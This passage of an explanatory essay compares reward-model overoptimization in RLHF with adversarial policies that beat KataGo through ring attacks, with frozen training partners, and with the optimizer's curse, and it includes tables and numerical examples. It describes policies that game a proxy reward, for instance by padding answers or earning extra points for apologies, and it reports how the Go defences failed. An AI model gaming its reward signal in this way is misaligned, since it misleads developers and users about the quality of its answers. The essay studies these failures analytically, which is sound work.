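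Some of what the adversary learned was specific to the version of KataGo it trained against. It also did well against a copy saved about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an earlier, weaker one. Its win rate against that weaker copy fell as it continued training against stronger ones. The researchers guess that the weak copy played many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones.

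### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The updated program almost never lost to the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained an adversary against each defended program.

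| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

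Defending against a known attack took fairly little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. But the defences generalized poorly. Most new attacks still used rings and differed from earlier ones in ways a person would hardly notice. One attack was of an entirely new kind and got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

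The transformer's vulnerability suggests that convolutional networks weren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that practises only against an equally strong copy of itself may leave parts of the game unexplored. If so, KataGo had itself overfitted to its training opponent before the adversary played it, as the SAD agents in Hanabi overfitted to their training partners.

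There seem to be no newer results on defending Go programs, but two studies from 2026 look at similar problems in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that in *Street Fighter*, training against a population of opponents generally made policies harder to exploit. But for every policy, an agent trained specifically to beat it eventually won more than half their games.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares card-game agents that were closely matched when they played each other. When each agent faced an opponent trained to exploit it, their results were 28 points apart, although the researchers trained only one such opponent per agent. Reward models can have similar hidden differences, as in the ensemble experiments, where the models differed only in their random seeds.

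### How far an opponent resembles a reward model

The adversary scored almost perfectly without the skill that such a score normally indicates, much as a policy can earn a high proxy score for a bad answer. The Go results also show that different systems can share a weakness, and that fixing one exploit may leave similar ones. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that four rounds of new labels reduced reward-model overoptimization but did not end it.

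A major difference is that KataGo loses when the adversary wins, whereas a reward model loses nothing when it overrates an answer. The error harms developers and users, who are not players in the training problem. Ordinary training for a higher score is enough to cause overoptimization, so the word "adversary" can also mislead by suggesting that the policy must be trying to defeat the reward model.

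The opponent comparison also doesn't explain why answers improve before they get worse. An RLHF policy starts out writing sensible text, where the reward model's scores are roughly right, so the first gains in score usually reflect better answers. The Go adversary started from a random network and only had to win, and playing good Go was never the easiest way to do that.

The adversary's wins over KataGo were also real, because the rules of Go decide the result. A policy that earns a high score from a reward model by padding its answer hasn't made the answer better.

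### The best of many noisy estimates

The comparison to a noisy measurement involves no second agent. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

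Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. Suppose option c has the highest estimate and option b has the highest true value. Then V_c ≥ V_b and μ_c ≤ μ_b, so

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side averages zero, because b is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, so the person who picks c can't expect it to turn out better than estimated.

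This is essentially the argument for why a policy's score with its training counterpart overestimates its average score. If we treat the policy's score with one reward model or partner as a noisy estimate of its average score with many, choosing the policy with the highest score produces an optimizer's curse. The inequality applies equally well to a set of noisy measurements, so it gives no reason to prefer the partner comparison.

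For a numerical example, suppose every option has a true value of 0 and its estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the highest estimate is

∫ v · n · F(v)^(n−1) · f(v) dv

where f is the normal density and F(v) is the chance that a single estimate is below v. With one option the average is 0. The best of 3 looks 0.85 too good, the best of 10 looks 1.54 too good, and the best of 100 looks 2.51 too good. The person has lost nothing by choosing, since every option was worth 0, but the estimate has become more misleading.

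Real differences between options reduce the disappointment. Suppose three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The person now picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.)

Errors that are correlated between options can also reduce how much the winner is overrated. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With independent errors, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the winner is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the average error is zero. A reward model that overrates every answer equally is similarly harmless.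 Correlation between several reward models' errors on the same answer has the opposite effect, which limits how much an ensemble helps.

### Why noise alone isn't enough

The optimizer's curse explains why the proxy score exceeds the true reward, but not why the true reward falls. Comparing three cases shows what else is needed to explain the fall. In each case, the proxy scores of ordinary answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their errors average zero.

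- Noise only: every answer has a true reward of 0.
- Quality and noise: real differences in quality and independent, normally distributed noise contribute equally to the variance of the scores. An answer's expected true reward is then half its score.
- Overrated detail: the score a measures how detailed an answer is, and the true reward is a − (a² − 1)/4. Extra detail helps up to a = 2 and does harm beyond that.

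The table shows what happens when a developer samples more answers and picks the one with the highest score:

| Answers sampled | Winning score | True reward, noise only | True reward, quality and noise | True reward, overrated detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.83 |

The winning scores are identical in all three cases, so the developer couldn't tell from them which case applied. Noise inflates the scores in the first two but, as Gao and colleagues showed, doesn't make a longer search harmful. The answers get worse only in the third case, which has no random error. With a million answers, the true reward in that case would be about −0.8, lower than that of an answer picked at random.

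More selection helps if the average true reward of answers with a given proxy score keeps rising with that score. If the average rises and then falls, enough selection does harm. Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n sampling as subject to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. But their theorem also allows steady improvement, even though selection still inflates the winning score, so whether the answers get worse must depend on how the proxy score relates to the true reward.

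Noise can cause true reward to decline if it affects some answers more than others. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary answers and 3 for strange ones. An ordinary answer that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, while a strange one that scores 5 has an expected true reward of only 5 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.5. A longer search that finds the strange answer raises the score by 2 and lowers the expected true reward by 1. But the strange answer's expected true reward is still above average, so this kind of noise can't explain policies that end up worse than where they started.

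Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, as this calculation does. If all the answers have equally noisy scores and the same prior, this shrinks every score by the same factor, so the developer has a more realistic expectation but picks the same answer. The remedy changes the choice only if the developer knows which scores are less reliable, and it can't correct a systematic bias toward detail that the developer hasn't noticed.

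### Where the three comparisons disagree

The next table sets the predictions beside the evidence on reward models.

| Question | Frozen partner | Frozen opponent | Noisy measurement | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exploit transfer to another evaluator? | Only to partners with compatible habits | Sometimes, through shared weaknesses | No, if the new errors are independent | Partly |
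| Does adding evaluators help? | Yes, if they resemble the partners the agent will meet | It makes exploits harder to find | Yes, to the extent that errors are independent | Yes, up to a limit |
| Does more optimization hurt? | Not with the training partner, but possibly with others | It hurts the opponent | It increases disappointment but needn't reduce quality | Often, after an initial improvement |
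| Is the training score real? | Yes | Yes | No, it is too high on average | No |

None of the three comparisons fits all the evidence on transfer. The ShapeWorld speaker's language was useless to a new listener, as we would expect if it were a private convention or independent noise. But reward models trained on quite different labels share a preference for long answers, much as different Go programs share a weakness to rings. The partial agreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models with different pretraining is consistent with all three comparisons.

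The noise comparison also needs some adjustment to fit reinforcement learning. If the errors were independent across answers, a policy couldn't learn to repeat them on new prompts. Lambert notes that gains in the proxy score do carry over to new prompts, so the policy must be exploiting errors that follow a pattern, such as extra points for apologies. The optimizer's curse can still apply if the options are whole policies or habits rather than single answers. A reward model might overrate apologies by chance, and training would then select apologising because chance raised its score the most. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove this error, because it affects all of them, but a second reward model with independent errors would reveal it.

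The noise comparison gives the most exact prediction about adding evaluators, which is the √k rule adjusted for correlated errors. Reward-model ensembles seem to follow this rule roughly. The Go experiments are a better guide to what happens when the search continues after a fix, because each defence stopped the known attack but a new adversary then found another.

None of the three comparisons alone predicts that answers will improve and then get worse. When an agent becomes a better response to its training partner, the team's score with that partner doesn't fall, and the adversary kept winning games. Equal, independent noise never makes the chosen answer worse on average. Each comparison needs the added assumption that the proxy score follows the true reward for a while and then departs from it, as in the example with overrated detail.

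Noisy measurement is clearly the best match on whether the training score is real, because it is the only one of the three comparisons in which the score is just an estimate. The partner comparison is more useful for choosing a test when the error is specific to one reward model, because it suggests keeping the policy and changing the evaluator. But someone who suspected an optimizer's curse would run much the same test, measuring the winner again with a different instrument.
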